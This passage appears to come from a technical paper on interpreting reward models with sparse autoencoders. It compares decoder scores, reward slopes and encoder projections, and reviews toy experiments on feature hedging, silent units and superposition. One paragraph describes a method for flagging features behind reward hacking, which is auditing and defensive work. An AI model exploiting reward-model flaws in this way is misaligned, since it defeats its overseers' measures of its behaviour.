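A small model shows how a feature can lower reward by one measure and have no relation to it by another. Let s be 1 if a response contains a real citation and 0 if not, and let n be 1 if it contains an invented citation and 0 if not. The two are independent and each is present in half of the responses, so the four possible combinations are equally common. The autoencoder has one feature for citations of any kind, f_1 = s + n, and one for invented citations, f_2 = n. The reward is f_1 − f_2, so the decoder scores are 1 and −1.

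| Real citation | Invented citation | f_1 | f_2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| no | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Responses with an invented citation have an average reward of 0.5, and so do responses without one. The slope for feature 2 is therefore 0. The formula gives the same result. Both s and n have a variance of 0.25, so Var(f_1) = 0.5, Var(f_2) = 0.25 and Cov(f_1, f_2) = 0.25. Then

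β_1 = 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5

β_2 = −1 + 0.25/0.25 = 0

Feature 2 is a suppressor, like the channel that records only the heartbeat. The reward depends on s, but the citation feature gives s + n, so subtracting f_2 removes the n.

Whether this reward model penalises invented citations depends on what the response is compared with. Replacing a real citation with an invented one leaves f_1 at 1 and raises f_2 from 0 to 1, so the reward falls by 1, which matches the decoder score. Adding an invented citation to a response that had none raises both features, which moves the activation along d_1 + d_2 and leaves the reward unchanged. The pattern of the concept "invented citation" is therefore d_1 + d_2, which has a score of 0, while d_2 is only the pattern of the feature f_2.

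If the reward is instead f_1 − 0.5 f_2, feature 2 has a decoder score of −0.5 and a slope of −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the two have opposite signs. An invented citation now adds half as much reward as a real one, so it lowers the reward compared with a real citation but raises it compared with no citation.

The decoder scores also depend on how the autoencoder divides activations into features. Since f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 = s d_1 + n(d_1 + d_2), a second autoencoder could have one feature for real citations and one for invented ones, with decoder vectors d_1 and d_1 + d_2. It would reconstruct every activation as well as the first. Its decoder scores would be 1 and 0, in agreement with its slopes. It would also be slightly sparser, averaging 1 active feature per response instead of 1.25.

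*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves a stronger result for activations that all lie along one line. Infinitely many TopK autoencoders reconstruct such activations perfectly, and the active decoder vectors of one can be arbitrarily close to perpendicular to those of another. The construction uses pairs of vectors tilted away from the line in opposite directions. Suppose the activation is always a·v, where v has length 1 and a is positive, and let u be a unit vector perpendicular to v. Take the vectors 0.5v + 0.866u and 0.5v − 0.866u. Their sum is v, so if both features fire at strength a, the reconstruction is perfect.

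If the reward direction is v + u, the reward is a plus the constant. The decoder scores of the pair are 1.37 and −0.37, but both slopes are 1 because both features always rise and fall together with the reward. The difference between the decoder scores comes entirely from the part of w_r along u, a direction in which these activations never vary. An autoencoder with the single feature v would give a decoder score of 1 and use one fewer feature, but TopK with k = 2 or more doesn't penalise the extra feature.

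*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the same choice in feature attribution, between interventional methods, which set an input to a baseline value and measure how the prediction changes, and conditional methods, which measure how the expected prediction changes when one observes the input's value. The decoder score is interventional, and the reward slope is conditional. The two kinds of method agree only if the inputs are mutually independent, although zero covariance is enough for a linear head and a slope.

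One objection to interventional methods is that they evaluate a model on inputs that never occur. In the citation example, f_2 = 1 with f_1 = 0 would mean an invented citation in a response with no citations. This objection barely affects the arithmetic at the last layer, because a linear head applies the same weights to possible and impossible activations. It matters more for interpretation, because no edit to the text could produce the change that the decoder score describes.

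*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the better method depends on the purpose. One experiment used a model trained on gene-activity data to look for true underlying causes. Conditional attributions found more of the true features when the model was sparse, while interventional attributions found more when the model spread its weight over correlated inputs. By the same reasoning, someone auditing what a reward model computes needs the decoder score, and someone asking which responses it scores highly needs the slope.

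### Overlapping directions

The decoder score differs from the slope when feature activities are correlated. The encoder projection can differ from both even when the activities are independent, because the vectors overlap.

As an example, suppose two concepts in a plane have decoder vectors a = (1, 0) and b = (0.5, 0.866), which are unit vectors 60 degrees apart. An exact detector for a has a dot product of 1 with a and 0 with b, which gives e_a = (1, −0.577). The exact detector for b is e_b = (0, 1.155). The table shows the scores for three reward directions.

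| Reward direction | Decoder scores (a, b) | Encoder projections (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.577) | 1, 0 | 1.33, −0.67 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| (1, −0.4) | 1, 0.15 | 1.23, −0.46 |

In the first row, concept b has no effect on reward, but its encoder projection is clearly negative. In the second, b raises reward by 0.5 per unit and has an encoder projection of zero. In the third, the decoder and encoder scores have opposite signs. If the activities of a and b are uncorrelated, the reward slopes equal the decoder scores in every row.

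A formula shows where the encoder projections come from. When there are as many features as dimensions and the detectors are exact, the reward direction equals Σ α_j e_j, because that sum has the right product with every decoder vector. Therefore

w_r·e_i = α_i ‖e_i‖² + Σ_{j≠i} α_j (e_i·e_j)

Like the formula for the slope, this one adds the weighted scores of other features to the feature's own score. The slope weights them by how the features' activities vary together, while the encoder projection weights them by how the detectors overlap. In the first row, b's own score is zero, so its encoder projection of −0.67 is a's score multiplied by e_a·e_b.

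The factor ‖e_i‖² also makes the sizes hard to compare. If d_i has length 1 and e_i·d_i = 1, then e_i has length at least 1, and it gets longer as it tilts away from d_i to reduce its overlap with neighbouring features' directions. Features in crowded parts of the space therefore tend to have larger encoder projections for the same effect on reward.

A decoder vector used to detect its own feature picks up the activity of overlapping features, as *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) also explains. This affects gradient times input, a popular attribution method that multiplies w_r·d_i by the projection h·d_i. When only b is present, at strength 1, the projection onto a is 0.5, so the method would assign half a unit of reward to concept a even though the response doesn't contain it. The contribution f_i α_i avoids this error to the extent that the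 encoder avoids picking up overlapping features.

Costa and Tolooshams define the effective interference between two features as (d_i·d_j) times the average product of their activities, so overlapping decoder vectors interfere only if the two features fire together. The correction in the reward slope has no factor d_i·d_j, so two features with orthogonal decoder vectors can still distort each other's slopes if they occur together in the text.

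### More features than dimensions

Exact detectors existed for a and b because there were two vectors in two dimensions. A dictionary with more features than dimensions cannot have an exact detector for every feature. The products e_i·d_j form a square matrix with one row and one column per feature. Exact detectors would make this the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else, and its rank would equal the number of features. But the matrix is the product of the encoder and decoder matrices, so its rank cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

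Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, work out how large the leftover products must be. With F features in d dimensions, and detectors scaled so that e_i·d_i = 1, the average squared product between different features is at least

(F − d) / (d(F − 1))

The proof uses the fact that if a matrix of rank d has diagonal entries that sum to F, its squared entries sum to at least F²/d. The diagonal contributes F to that sum, so the off-diagonal entries must contribute the rest. Three vectors at 120 degrees in a plane exactly reach the resulting bound on the mean squared off-diagonal entry. The bound is 1/4 in this case, and each detector responds to the other two vectors with a strength of −0.5.

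In larger spaces each product can be small. For 16,384 features in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is 0.00018, which corresponds to a typical product of about 0.014. If 64 features fire at strength 1 and their cross-talk has random signs, they still disturb a detector's reading by about 0.11. Borobia and colleagues distinguish recovering the strengths of features from detecting which features are present. No linear detector can recover all the strengths exactly, but a threshold can still correctly identify which features are present if there are few at a time. A feature can therefore fire on exactly the right responses even though other features affect how strongly it fires.

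They also derive the best detector for a given dictionary. The detector that minimises the total squared cross-talk for feature i is proportional to M⁻¹d_i, where M is the sum of d_j d_jᵀ over all features. If the activities are uncorrelated and have equal variances, M is proportional to the covariance of the reconstructed activations, Σ, and the best detector is the filter that Fel and colleagues derive for a single concept, Σ⁻¹v. An encoder vector that detects its feature well is therefore a decoder vector multiplied by an inverse covariance, which suggests how to undo the tilt.

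### Weighting by the covariance of the activations

The detector of feature i receives the input u_i = e_i·h + c_i. Since the reward is w_r·h + b_r, the covariance of this input with the reward is

Cov(u_i, r) = e_iᵀ Σ_h w_r

where Σ_h is the covariance matrix of the activations. The encoder projection is the same expression without Σ_h. It treats the activations as if they varied equally in every direction, and putting the covariance back turns it into a statement about how the detector's input goes with reward.

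If the activities of a and b in the two-concept example are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, then Σ_h e_a = a and Σ_h e_b = b, so the weighted projections are the decoder scores, a·w_r and b·w_r. In the first row of the table, the misleading values of 1.33 and −0.67 become 1 and 0. If the activities are correlated, the weighted projection also includes contributions from the scores of accompanying features, as the slope does.

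However, the weighted projection concerns the detector's input, not its output activity. For a ReLU feature, if the input and the reward are jointly Gaussian, the covariance of the activity with reward equals the covariance of the input with reward times the probability that the feature is active, so the two covariances have the same sign. But the input of a sparse feature is seldom close to Gaussian, and most of its variation can occur while the feature is inactive.

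For example, suppose a feature fires on 1% of responses, always with strength 2 and a reward of 1. On the rest, the detector's input is below zero. Half of these have an input of −0.5 and a reward of −1, and the other half have an input of −1.5 and a reward of 1. The input's covariance with reward is −0.47, but the activity's is +0.02. The negative covariance comes only from variation below the threshold, which the autoencoder discards. With TopK, the threshold varies from response to response, so e_i and Σ_h are not enough to compute the slope.

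### How often a feature fires

Rare features with large decoder scores add little to the average reward, but they can account for more of its spread. For example, if two features both fire at strength 1, one with a decoder score of 2 that fires on 0.1% of responses contributes 0.002 to the average, while one with a score of 0.1 that fires on 50% contributes 0.05.

A feature that fires at strength 1 with probability p contributes α²p(1 − p) to the variance of reward if it is uncorrelated with the other features. This is 0.0040 for the rare feature and 0.0025 for the common one. The rare feature contributes more because it produces a few large differences in reward.

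For preferences between two responses to one prompt, the split becomes

r_c − r_r = Σ α_i (f_i,c − f_i,r) + w_r·(ε_c − ε_r)

where c marks the chosen response and r the rejected one. The constants cancel, and so do features that are equally active in both responses. In the Bradley–Terry model this difference is the logarithm of the odds that people choose the first response. If the rare feature fires in only one of the two, it multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. The common feature multiplies them by 1.1, but it differs between the responses far more often.

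Beigi and colleagues take frequency into account when looking for features behind reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward model. They compute each feature's average contribution on a set of hacked responses, subtract its normal average and divide by its normal standard deviation. They flag a feature as suspicious if its average contribution on the hacked responses is positive and the standardised value exceeds 2.

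The decoder score multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of that value, so its size cancels, apart from a small constant added to avoid division by zero. Since activities are never negative, the rule selects a feature if its decoder score is positive and it fires much more strongly than usual on hacked responses. A feature with a negligible decoder score can therefore pass. The rule finds features that mark hacked responses, but seeing how much reward they supply still requires looking at the contributions.

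### Conditions for agreement

| Comparison | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|
| Decoder score and reward slope | The feature's activity is uncorrelated with the error along w_r and with every other feature that has a nonzero decoder score |
| Decoder score and encoder projection | The difference e_i − d_i is at right angles to w_r |
| Encoder projection and Cov(u_i, r), up to a common factor | The activations vary equally in all directions, or w_r is an eigenvector of their covariance matrix |
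| Rankings by decoder score and by average contribution | The features have the same average activity |

The first condition is about the text and the second is about the geometry, and neither implies the other. If an autoencoder's encoder and decoder use the same orthonormal vectors, it satisfies the second condition for every reward direction, but its features may still fire together. Conversely, independent features can have steeply tilted encoder vectors, as a and b do.

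A dictionary with more features than the space has dimensions cannot be orthonormal. The second condition can then hold for all features only through a coincidence between the reward direction and the tilts, or by tying e_i to d_i and accepting the cross-talk. It can easily hold for particular features, such as one with few close neighbours. Scores can also agree because several corrections happen to cancel, but this agreement may disappear on a different set of responses.

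### Final normalisation and earlier layers

All of this assumes that the autoencoder works on the very activations that the head multiplies by w_r. Most language models rescale the last activation to a standard size first, a step called normalisation. If the autoencoder comes after this step, nothing changes. If it comes before, the reward is, apart from a constant factor and some learned weights that one can fold into w_r,

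r = w_r·h/‖h‖ + b_r

For any one response, the contributions still add up to the reward once one divides them all by ‖h‖. But changing a feature also changes ‖h‖, and with it the contribution of every other feature. The effect of a small change in f_i is

∂r/∂f_i = (1/‖h‖) [w_r·d_i − (w_r·h)(h·d_i)/‖h‖²]

Suppose h = (3, 4) and w_r = (1, 0), so the reward is 3/5 + b_r = 0.6 + b_r. A feature with the decoder vector (0, 1) has a decoder score of zero, but raising it by 1 lowers the reward to 3/5.83 + b_r, a loss of about 0.09, because the activation gets longer while its first entry stays the same. A feature that points along h has a decoder score of 0.6, but changing its strength only changes the activation's length, which normalisation removes. When two responses are compared, the constant b_dec no longer cancels, because it is divided by a different length for each response.

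Researchers often hold the length fixed when they compute contributions. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error in GPT-2 Small, a language model. They studied its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. For each head, they compared the fixed-length estimate of its direct effect on the correct next word with the effect of subtracting its output before the final normalisation. Over 1,000 texts, the average error was 49% of the average size of the effect. They then retrained the model to work without normalisation, and the error fell to zero, as it must algebraically. A control model retrained with normalisation had an error of 58%.

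These figures are for whole attention heads and word predictions. Removing a single feature usually changes the activation's length less than removing a head does, so the error for a decoder score may well be smaller. Nadaf treats the normalisation as part of w_r when deriving the decomposition but keeps it when running the model. This alone can make the derived effects differ from the measured ones.

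For an autoencoder at an earlier layer, the reward is a nonlinear function of the activation, r = s(h), so the gradient ∇s(h) replaces the fixed vector w_r. Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the reward changes with the corresponding entry of h, so raising f_i by a small amount δ changes the reward by approximately δ ∇s(h)·d_i. One backward pass through the network is enough to estimate this change for every feature. The gradient, and therefore the score, varies between responses. A feature can raise reward in one context and lower it in another, so its average score may be close to zero. Each token also has its own gradient, because later layers can move information from any part of the text to the last token, where the head computes the reward.

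Nadaf's library computes w_r·d_i for an autoencoder at any chosen layer. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum, and the last activation is the total. The product w_r·d_i therefore captures only the direct path, on which the feature's vector reaches the head unchanged, and omits the feature's effects through later layers.

Methods that are interchangeable at the last layer can also disagree here. Fel and colleagues list seven ways to measure how much a readout relies on a direction v, including taking the gradient, removing the direction and swapping in its value from another example. For a linear readout with weights w, they prove that each measure is a multiple of w·v, so all seven are zero when w·v is zero. For a nonlinear readout, some can be zero while others are not. For instance, if later layers cap a feature's effect at strength 1, a feature that fires at strength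 3 has zero gradient, but removing it would eliminate the whole capped effect.

Baroni and colleagues tested whether normalisation is the main cause of errors in gradient estimates at earlier layers. They used 480 prompts with varying names, places and objects, and paired each prompt with versions with the names in a different order. They replaced activations from one prompt in a pair with those from the other, and compared the true change in output with the gradient estimate. Gradient estimates for the model without normalisation were no more accurate than those for the control, so most of the error probably comes from the other nonlinear parts of the network.

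## Experiments on small models whose true features are known

Decoder and encoder scores are calculated from the autoencoder's vectors, and training may produce vectors that differ from the directions the network really uses. A decoder score can then be wrong even though the arithmetic is right. This is hard to detect in a language model because nobody knows the true directions to check the vectors against. If a feature labelled "polite tone" gets a negative decoder score, the reward model may really give polite text a lower reward, or the decoder vector may contain part of another direction.

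Researchers therefore build artificial models in which they choose the directions. They pick a set of vectors, called true features, and create each sample by switching on a few at random and adding them up. They then train an autoencoder on these sums. A feature that the autoencoder learns is called a "unit" here. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) treats such tests as a minimum standard. Autoencoders are built on the assumption that activations are sums of fixed directions, so a design that fails when this is true by construction is unlikely to work on a real language model. Passing is weaker evidence that a design will work on a real model, because nobody knows how many features real models have or how strongly those features correlate.

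None of these experiments used a reward model. What they imply for reward scores is an inference from the algebra.

### Units that match a feature but never fire

Researchers usually count a true feature as recovered if some decoder vector points in nearly the same direction. They measure this by the cosine, the dot product of the two vectors after both are scaled to length 1, and a common threshold is 0.90. This check uses only the decoder vector. One researcher tested whether the matched units also respond to their features.

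The experiment used a small network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them, with a ReLU on each output. The network represented 22 of the 32 features well. The researcher trained TopK autoencoders with 128 units on the 8-dimensional activations and compared a good one, which keeps 4 units active per input, with a deliberately degraded one, which keeps 13.

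The researcher matched each of the 22 features to the unit with the highest absolute cosine and then ran two tests. The ablation test measured how far the feature's output fell when the feature was presented alone and the matched unit's activity was set to zero. The steering test measured how far the output rose when the feature was absent and the unit was forced on. Specificity is the change in the feature's own output divided by the average absolute change in the other outputs. At a specificity of 1, the intervention changes the feature's output only as much as it changes the other outputs on average.

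In the first run, the median ablation specificity was 169 for the good autoencoder and exactly zero for the degraded one. The degraded autoencoder's median was zero because, for 17 of the 22 features, the matched unit never fired in 500 samples that contained the feature, and ablating a unit that is already at zero changes nothing. The same happened to 2 of the 22 features in the good autoencoder, both with cosines above 0.9999.

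The figure of 17 of 22 (77%) includes every feature's best match, good or bad. The researcher singles out only one of the 17, with a cosine of 0.92, as passing the threshold of 0.90, so 77% is not the failure rate among close matches. A second run gives a better estimate of that rate because it counted only matches above the threshold. For this run, the researcher retrained both autoencoders with settings that make the results exactly repeatable on one type of computer.

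| Second run | Good autoencoder | Degraded autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Features matched above 0.90, of 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Matched but silent | 2 | 3 |
| Median ablation specificity (95% interval) | 134 (107–167) | 68 (22–106) |
| Median steering specificity (95% interval) | 38 (33–42) | 17 (14–21) |

The silent matches all had high cosines, 0.9997 and 0.9998 in the good autoencoder and 0.986, 0.994 and 0.9995 in the degraded one. Among the units that did fire, those with higher cosines tended to have higher ablation specificity, but the correlation between cosine and the logarithm of specificity was 0.86 in the good autoencoder and only 0.47 in the degraded one. The cosine was therefore less informative in the degraded autoencoder, where an auditor would need it most.

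Some units stay silent because their activations are never among the k largest. This seems to have been the main cause in the degraded autoencoder's first run. Thirteen active units in an 8-dimensional space can reproduce the same activation in many ways, so little forces a particular unit to match a particular feature. Some margins were so small that rounding differences in the last digit changed the outcome. When the researcher repeated the second run on a different operating system, the degraded autoencoder's counts rose from 18 matched and 3 silent to 19 matched and 4 silent.

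In a reward model, a unit that failed to fire in this way would affect the scores that use activity. Its decoder vector points the right way, so w_r·d_i would still give the feature's direct effect on reward. But the unit's contribution would be zero on every response that contains the feature, so the feature would appear to add no reward. The reward slope would depend only on the other times the unit fires, and would be undefined if there were none.

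These results come from two autoencoders in a toy setting, and the second run used one random seed for each. The tests also present features one at a time, whereas real text combines many. The exact rates are unlikely to carry over, but the experiment shows that the decoder can match a feature almost perfectly even when the encoder never responds to it.

### Two features on one axis

On the reference computer, every silent match in the second run had another cause, which comes from superposition. A network with fewer dimensions than features can store two features on one axis, pointing in opposite directions. This causes little error if the two rarely occur together, because a feature that is active alone makes the other's output negative, and the ReLU sets negative outputs to zero.

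Features 1 and 8 formed such a pair, with a cosine of −0.9998. Let a be the unit vector in the direction of feature 1, so that feature 8 has direction −a. Unit 78 of the good autoencoder had a decoder vector along a. Suppose, for simplicity, that its encoder vector was also a and its offset was zero.

When feature 1 is present at strength 1, the activation is a, the encoder computes a·a = 1, and unit 78 fires. When feature 8 is present instead, the activation is −a and the encoder computes −1, but the unit's activity can't be negative, so it stays at zero. The matching step ignores signs, so a cosine of −1 between a and −a counts as a perfect match. Unit 78 was therefore the best match for both features, but its ablation specificity was 535 for feature 1 and zero for feature 8.

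Steering works because the researcher can set the activity to a value the encoder would never produce. With an activity of −1, the decoder adds −1 × a, which is the direction of feature 8. That feature's output rises, with a specificity of 310. The two autoencoders contained five such cases, with steering specificities from 143 to 310 and ablation effects of zero. An early version of the steering code always pushed in the positive direction. When tested on a feature with the opposite sign, it reported an effect of exactly zero because the ReLU cut off the change.

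The researcher concludes that a unit can be useless for monitoring a feature and still be good for steering it. That is true of the axis, but it is doubtful that unit 78 represents feature 8 in any useful sense, because a matching rule that took sign into account would not have paired them. The actual rule also keeps only the best match, so it would have missed a second unit that fires for feature 8 and has a cosine of 0.999 with it.

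An auditor who made this match in a reward model would get the sign of the effect wrong. A linear head must give the two features opposite effects, since w_r·(−a) = −(w_r·a). Suppose feature 1 raises reward by 0.5 and feature 8 lowers it by 0.5. The values measured for unit 78 are then correct for feature 1 but wrong for feature 8. The unit's decoder score is 0.5, so the auditor would mistake feature 8's penalty for a bonus. Its encoder projection is also positive. Its contribution on a response with feature 8 is zero, although the reward falls by 0.5.

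### Activities that are too small

The same researcher used Gao and colleagues' check to measure how much the penalty on total activity (the L1 penalty) shrinks activities. For each input, the check keeps the decoder and the autoencoder's choice of units fixed, and adjusts only those units' activities to reconstruct the input as well as possible. If the original activities were already the best ones, they will not change.

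With about four active units per input, the adjustment removed 91% of the L1 autoencoder's reconstruction error and raised its average activity by 22.5%. In a TopK autoencoder, it removed 65% of the error but lowered the average activity by only 0.05%. The TopK activities were therefore inexact, but not too low on average. TopK also recovered all 22 well-represented features in each of three runs, while the L1 autoencoder recovered 77% of them.

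If every activity is 1/1.225 of its true value, contributions are about 18% too small in magnitude, and the missing reward ends up in the error term w_r·ε. The reward slope is 22.5% too large in magnitude, because the same difference in reward is divided by a smaller difference in activity. The decoder score does not change if the decoder vectors have a fixed length. Uniform shrinkage would therefore leave the signs and the ranking by decoder score unchanged. It would still distort a comparison between an L1 autoencoder's slopes and its decoder scores, because the slopes would look larger even for independent features.

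### A small test on GPT-2

The researcher also ran the matching and the two tests on a published autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts such as astronomy, beekeeping and law. The true directions in GPT-2 Small are unknown, so for each concept the researcher wrote eight prompts with it and eight without it, and used the difference between the average activations instead. This difference is the pattern of a yes-or-no concept, estimated from very little data.

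Only 7 of the 83 concepts had a unit with a cosine of at least 0.5, a much lower threshold than in the toy model. One of the seven units never fired on the prompts that contained its concept. The median specificity was 1.6 for ablation and 2.2 for steering, but both 95% intervals included values below 1, so even the matched units did not clearly affect their own concept more than other concepts.

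One unit was the closest match for eight concepts, among them astronomy, cryptography and law. It may respond to something they share, or the estimated directions may resemble one another because the prompts do. Adding prompts written from a single template made it more common for concepts to share a closest unit, which gives the second explanation some support. One silent unit out of seven is too little data to estimate a rate, and the poor matches could come from the estimated directions as easily as from the autoencoder.

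### Correlated features in a narrow dictionary

A silent unit can have a correct decoder vector, but feature hedging makes the decoder vector itself wrong. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied autoencoders with fewer units than there are true features. They found that a unit which should represent one feature also picks up part of any correlated feature that has no unit of its own.

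Their simplest experiments used two features at right angles in 50 dimensions and an autoencoder with one unit, which ought to represent feature 1 and ignore feature 2. Each feature had strength 1 when present. Feature 1 was present in a quarter of the samples, and the researchers varied how often feature 2 appeared with and without it.

A short calculation predicts the results. Suppose the unit fires at strength 1 exactly when feature 1 is present. The decoder vector that minimises the squared error is then the average activation with feature 1 minus the average activation without it. If v_1 and v_2 are the true directions, this gives

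d_1 = v_1 + c v_2, where c = P(2 | 1) − P(2 | not 1)

The constant vector b_dec becomes the average activation without feature 1, which is P(2 | not 1) v_2.

| Relation between the features | P(2 given 1) | P(2 given not 1) | Predicted c | What the unit learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Feature 1 only |
| Feature 2 occurs only with feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Feature 1 plus about a quarter as much of feature 2 |
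| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2, if the L1 penalty is low |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

In the independent case, b_dec had absorbed feature 2 at a strength of 0.2, as the formula predicts. In the second case, the observed share was slightly higher than 0.2 because the encoder vector also had a positive component along feature 2, so the unit fired more strongly when both features were present. For a unit with tied vectors and no constants, minimising the squared error gives a share of 0.24.

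A stronger L1 penalty helped only under positive correlation, where raising it from 0.001 to 0.1 removed the leak. In that case the leak makes the unit fire when feature 2 occurs alone, and the penalty suppresses this extra activity. A positive leak doesn't make the unit fire more often if feature 2 never occurs alone, and a negative leak doesn't add activity either. With two units, the autoencoder recovered both features exactly under positive and negative correlation, even at the low penalty. The leak therefore came from having only one unit, and the correlation determined its sign.

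The consequence for the decoder score follows directly. If R_1 = w_r·v_1 and R_2 = w_r·v_2 are the true effects of the two features on reward, then

w_r·d_1 = R_1 + c R_2

so the score of the first feature gains c times the effect of the second. Say that feature 1 is "contains a citation" and raises reward by 0.2, and that feature 2 is "the citation is invented" and lowers it by 1. An invented citation can only occur in a response with a citation, and a narrow dictionary may have a single unit for both. With c = 0.25, the decoder score is 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05. The score suggests that the reward model slightly dislikes citations, although a citation by itself raises the reward. (Scaling d_1 back to length 1 divides the score by 1.03.)

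Chanin and colleagues also found the leak in the encoder vector, in about the same proportion, so the encoder projection moves in the same direction. This distinguishes hedging from feature absorption, which affects the two vectors differently. The contribution has the same error as the decoder score. On a response with a genuine citation, the contribution would be about −0.05, and the error term would contain the remaining 0.25.

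If one citation in five is invented, responses with a citation gain 0.2 and lose an average of 0.2 × 1, so the slope of reward on the presence of a citation is zero. Hedging moves the decoder score from the true effect, 0.2, to almost zero as well. With one unit and a least-squares decoder, the decoder score and the slope must be equal, because the formula that relates them contains no other units. Close agreement between decoder scores and reward slopes can therefore mean that the features are independent, or that the dictionary is too narrow to separate them. In the second case, neither score measures the effect of the feature alone.

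Chanin and colleagues also looked for hedging in autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2b. They added 64 units to a trained autoencoder and continued training both it and the original on the same 250 million tokens. If an old unit's decoder vector contained part of a feature that now had its own unit, that vector should change along the new unit's direction. They measured this change and subtracted the change along 64 random directions. In one example, the new unit was for style sheets in web pages, and the old unit whose decoder vector lost the most along that unit's direction was for the HTML attribute that links to them.

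The measured hedging fell as the dictionaries grew. It was much greater at 4,096 units or fewer, but did not reach zero at 65,536. The measure counts movement in either direction along the new vectors, so it doesn't show how large c is for any one unit. Random directions are also a lenient comparison, since real activations vary mostly in certain directions and any drift in the decoder vectors probably does too.

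### Too few active units

A dictionary with enough units can still mix features if too few units can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a model with five orthogonal features, with an average of two present at a time. One feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others. They trained autoencoders with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active units per input across a batch rather than the number for each input.

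With two active units on average, the autoencoder learned the features exactly. With an average of 1.8, the four units for the correlated features each absorbed part of the shared feature, even though training had started from the correct solution. When the researchers changed the correlation to −0.4, the units absorbed a negative part of the shared feature, and when they set it to zero, the units absorbed none of it.

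The cause is again the reconstruction error. In a larger model with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, the researchers limited the autoencoder to 5 active units. The trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one built from the true directions had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. The trained autoencoder's error was lower because a unit that contains a bit of an omitted feature makes up for some of what the limit leaves out. Choosing between the dictionaries by reconstruction error would therefore have selected the wrong one.

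A worked example in their proof shows the size of the effect. Feature 1 occurs alone in 40% of samples and together with feature 2 in another 40%. Neither occurs in the rest, and only one unit may be active. A unit that represents feature 1 exactly has an expected error of 0.4, because it misses feature 2 whenever both occur. A unit that mixes the two features in proportions of 0.6 to 0.4 has an expected error of 0.154.

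The general proof shows that, for autoencoders with tied vectors and no constants, the correct solution is not even a local minimum if the limit sometimes excludes a feature that is present. The proof predicts a positive leak between any two features that occur together, but in the experiments the leak had the same sign as the correlation and disappeared when the features were uncorrelated. This is probably because the trained autoencoders have a constant vector, which absorbs the average level of each feature and leaves only the variation around it.

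Too many active units also caused mixing, but less than too few did. With 18 active units in the 50-feature model, many units were still correct, while with 5 every unit was affected. Starting with too many and lowering the number during training gave the correct features, but starting with too few and raising it did not. The two problems can also combine. An autoencoder with 25 units for the 50 features still hedged even at its best setting of about 7.6 active units, which is the average number of the 25 most common features present.

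The error in reward scores has the same form as in a narrow dictionary. Each decoder score includes a share of the correlated features' effects, which is positive for features that tend to occur together and negative for features that tend not to. This again moves the score towards the reward slope. It also makes steering less selective, because adding d_i to an activation changes several features at once. If a share is negative, steering may push the activation towards something that never occurs in the model's normal activations.

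Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that autoencoders for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2b should have about 200 to 250 active units, and found that most openly available autoencoders have fewer than 100. The autoencoder that Shi and colleagues trained on a reward model has 64. The right number depends on the model and the layer, so this is only a reason to check that autoencoder for mixing.

### How much depends on the set-up

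The results of these experiments conflict on which half of the autoencoder is at fault. For silent units, the decoder vectors were right and the encoder failed to use them. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found that the decoder was mostly at fault. They had good reason to suspect the encoder, because it has to find the active features in a single step. With a million concepts, 100 of them active, a method that solves for the active set separately on each input needs about 920 dimensions, while a purely linear readout needs about 20,000.

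To find the cause, they kept an autoencoder's learned decoder vectors and replaced its encoder with such a method, but this did not close the gap. When they gave the same method the true directions instead, it recovered the features almost perfectly, even in combinations that had not occurred in training. The learned decoder vectors pointed in substantially wrong directions. An error of this kind directly affects the decoder score, and a better encoder can't remove it.

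*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) shows that decoder vectors can match the true features poorly. The model had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with up to about eight present at a time, and some features could occur only together with a parent feature. Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders with an L1 penalty across ten settings. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no autoencoder recovered all the features. For the typical feature, the best cosine with any decoder vector averaged between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting. The density of active features in the autoencoders was 10 to 28 times the true density.

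Training twice as long did not help in the one setting where Plascencia tried it. Doubling the units from 256 to 512 raised the typical cosine from 0.57 to 0.71. No unit met the strict definition of a merger between two features, although theory predicts such mergers for features that occur together. What happens in crowded models may therefore be more complicated than the tidy leaks seen in models with two or five features.

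One can estimate the rate of sign errors from these cosines. If the reward direction were random, a decoder vector and the true direction would have scores of opposite sign with probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. A cosine of 0.60 is an angle of 53 degrees, so about 30% of the signs would be wrong. At a cosine of 0.90, the usual threshold for recovery, 14% would still be wrong. The errors would fall mostly on features with small effects. A real reward direction is not random, so these rates are only a rough guide.

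Larger artificial models fall between these extremes. SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies among the features, and about 34 features are present at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 4,096 units on it and tested how well each unit detects its closest feature. The best design reached an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means no missed or false detections. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974, so the information was present in the activations. Stronger correlations between the features improved reconstruction and slightly worsened detection, as expected from hedging.

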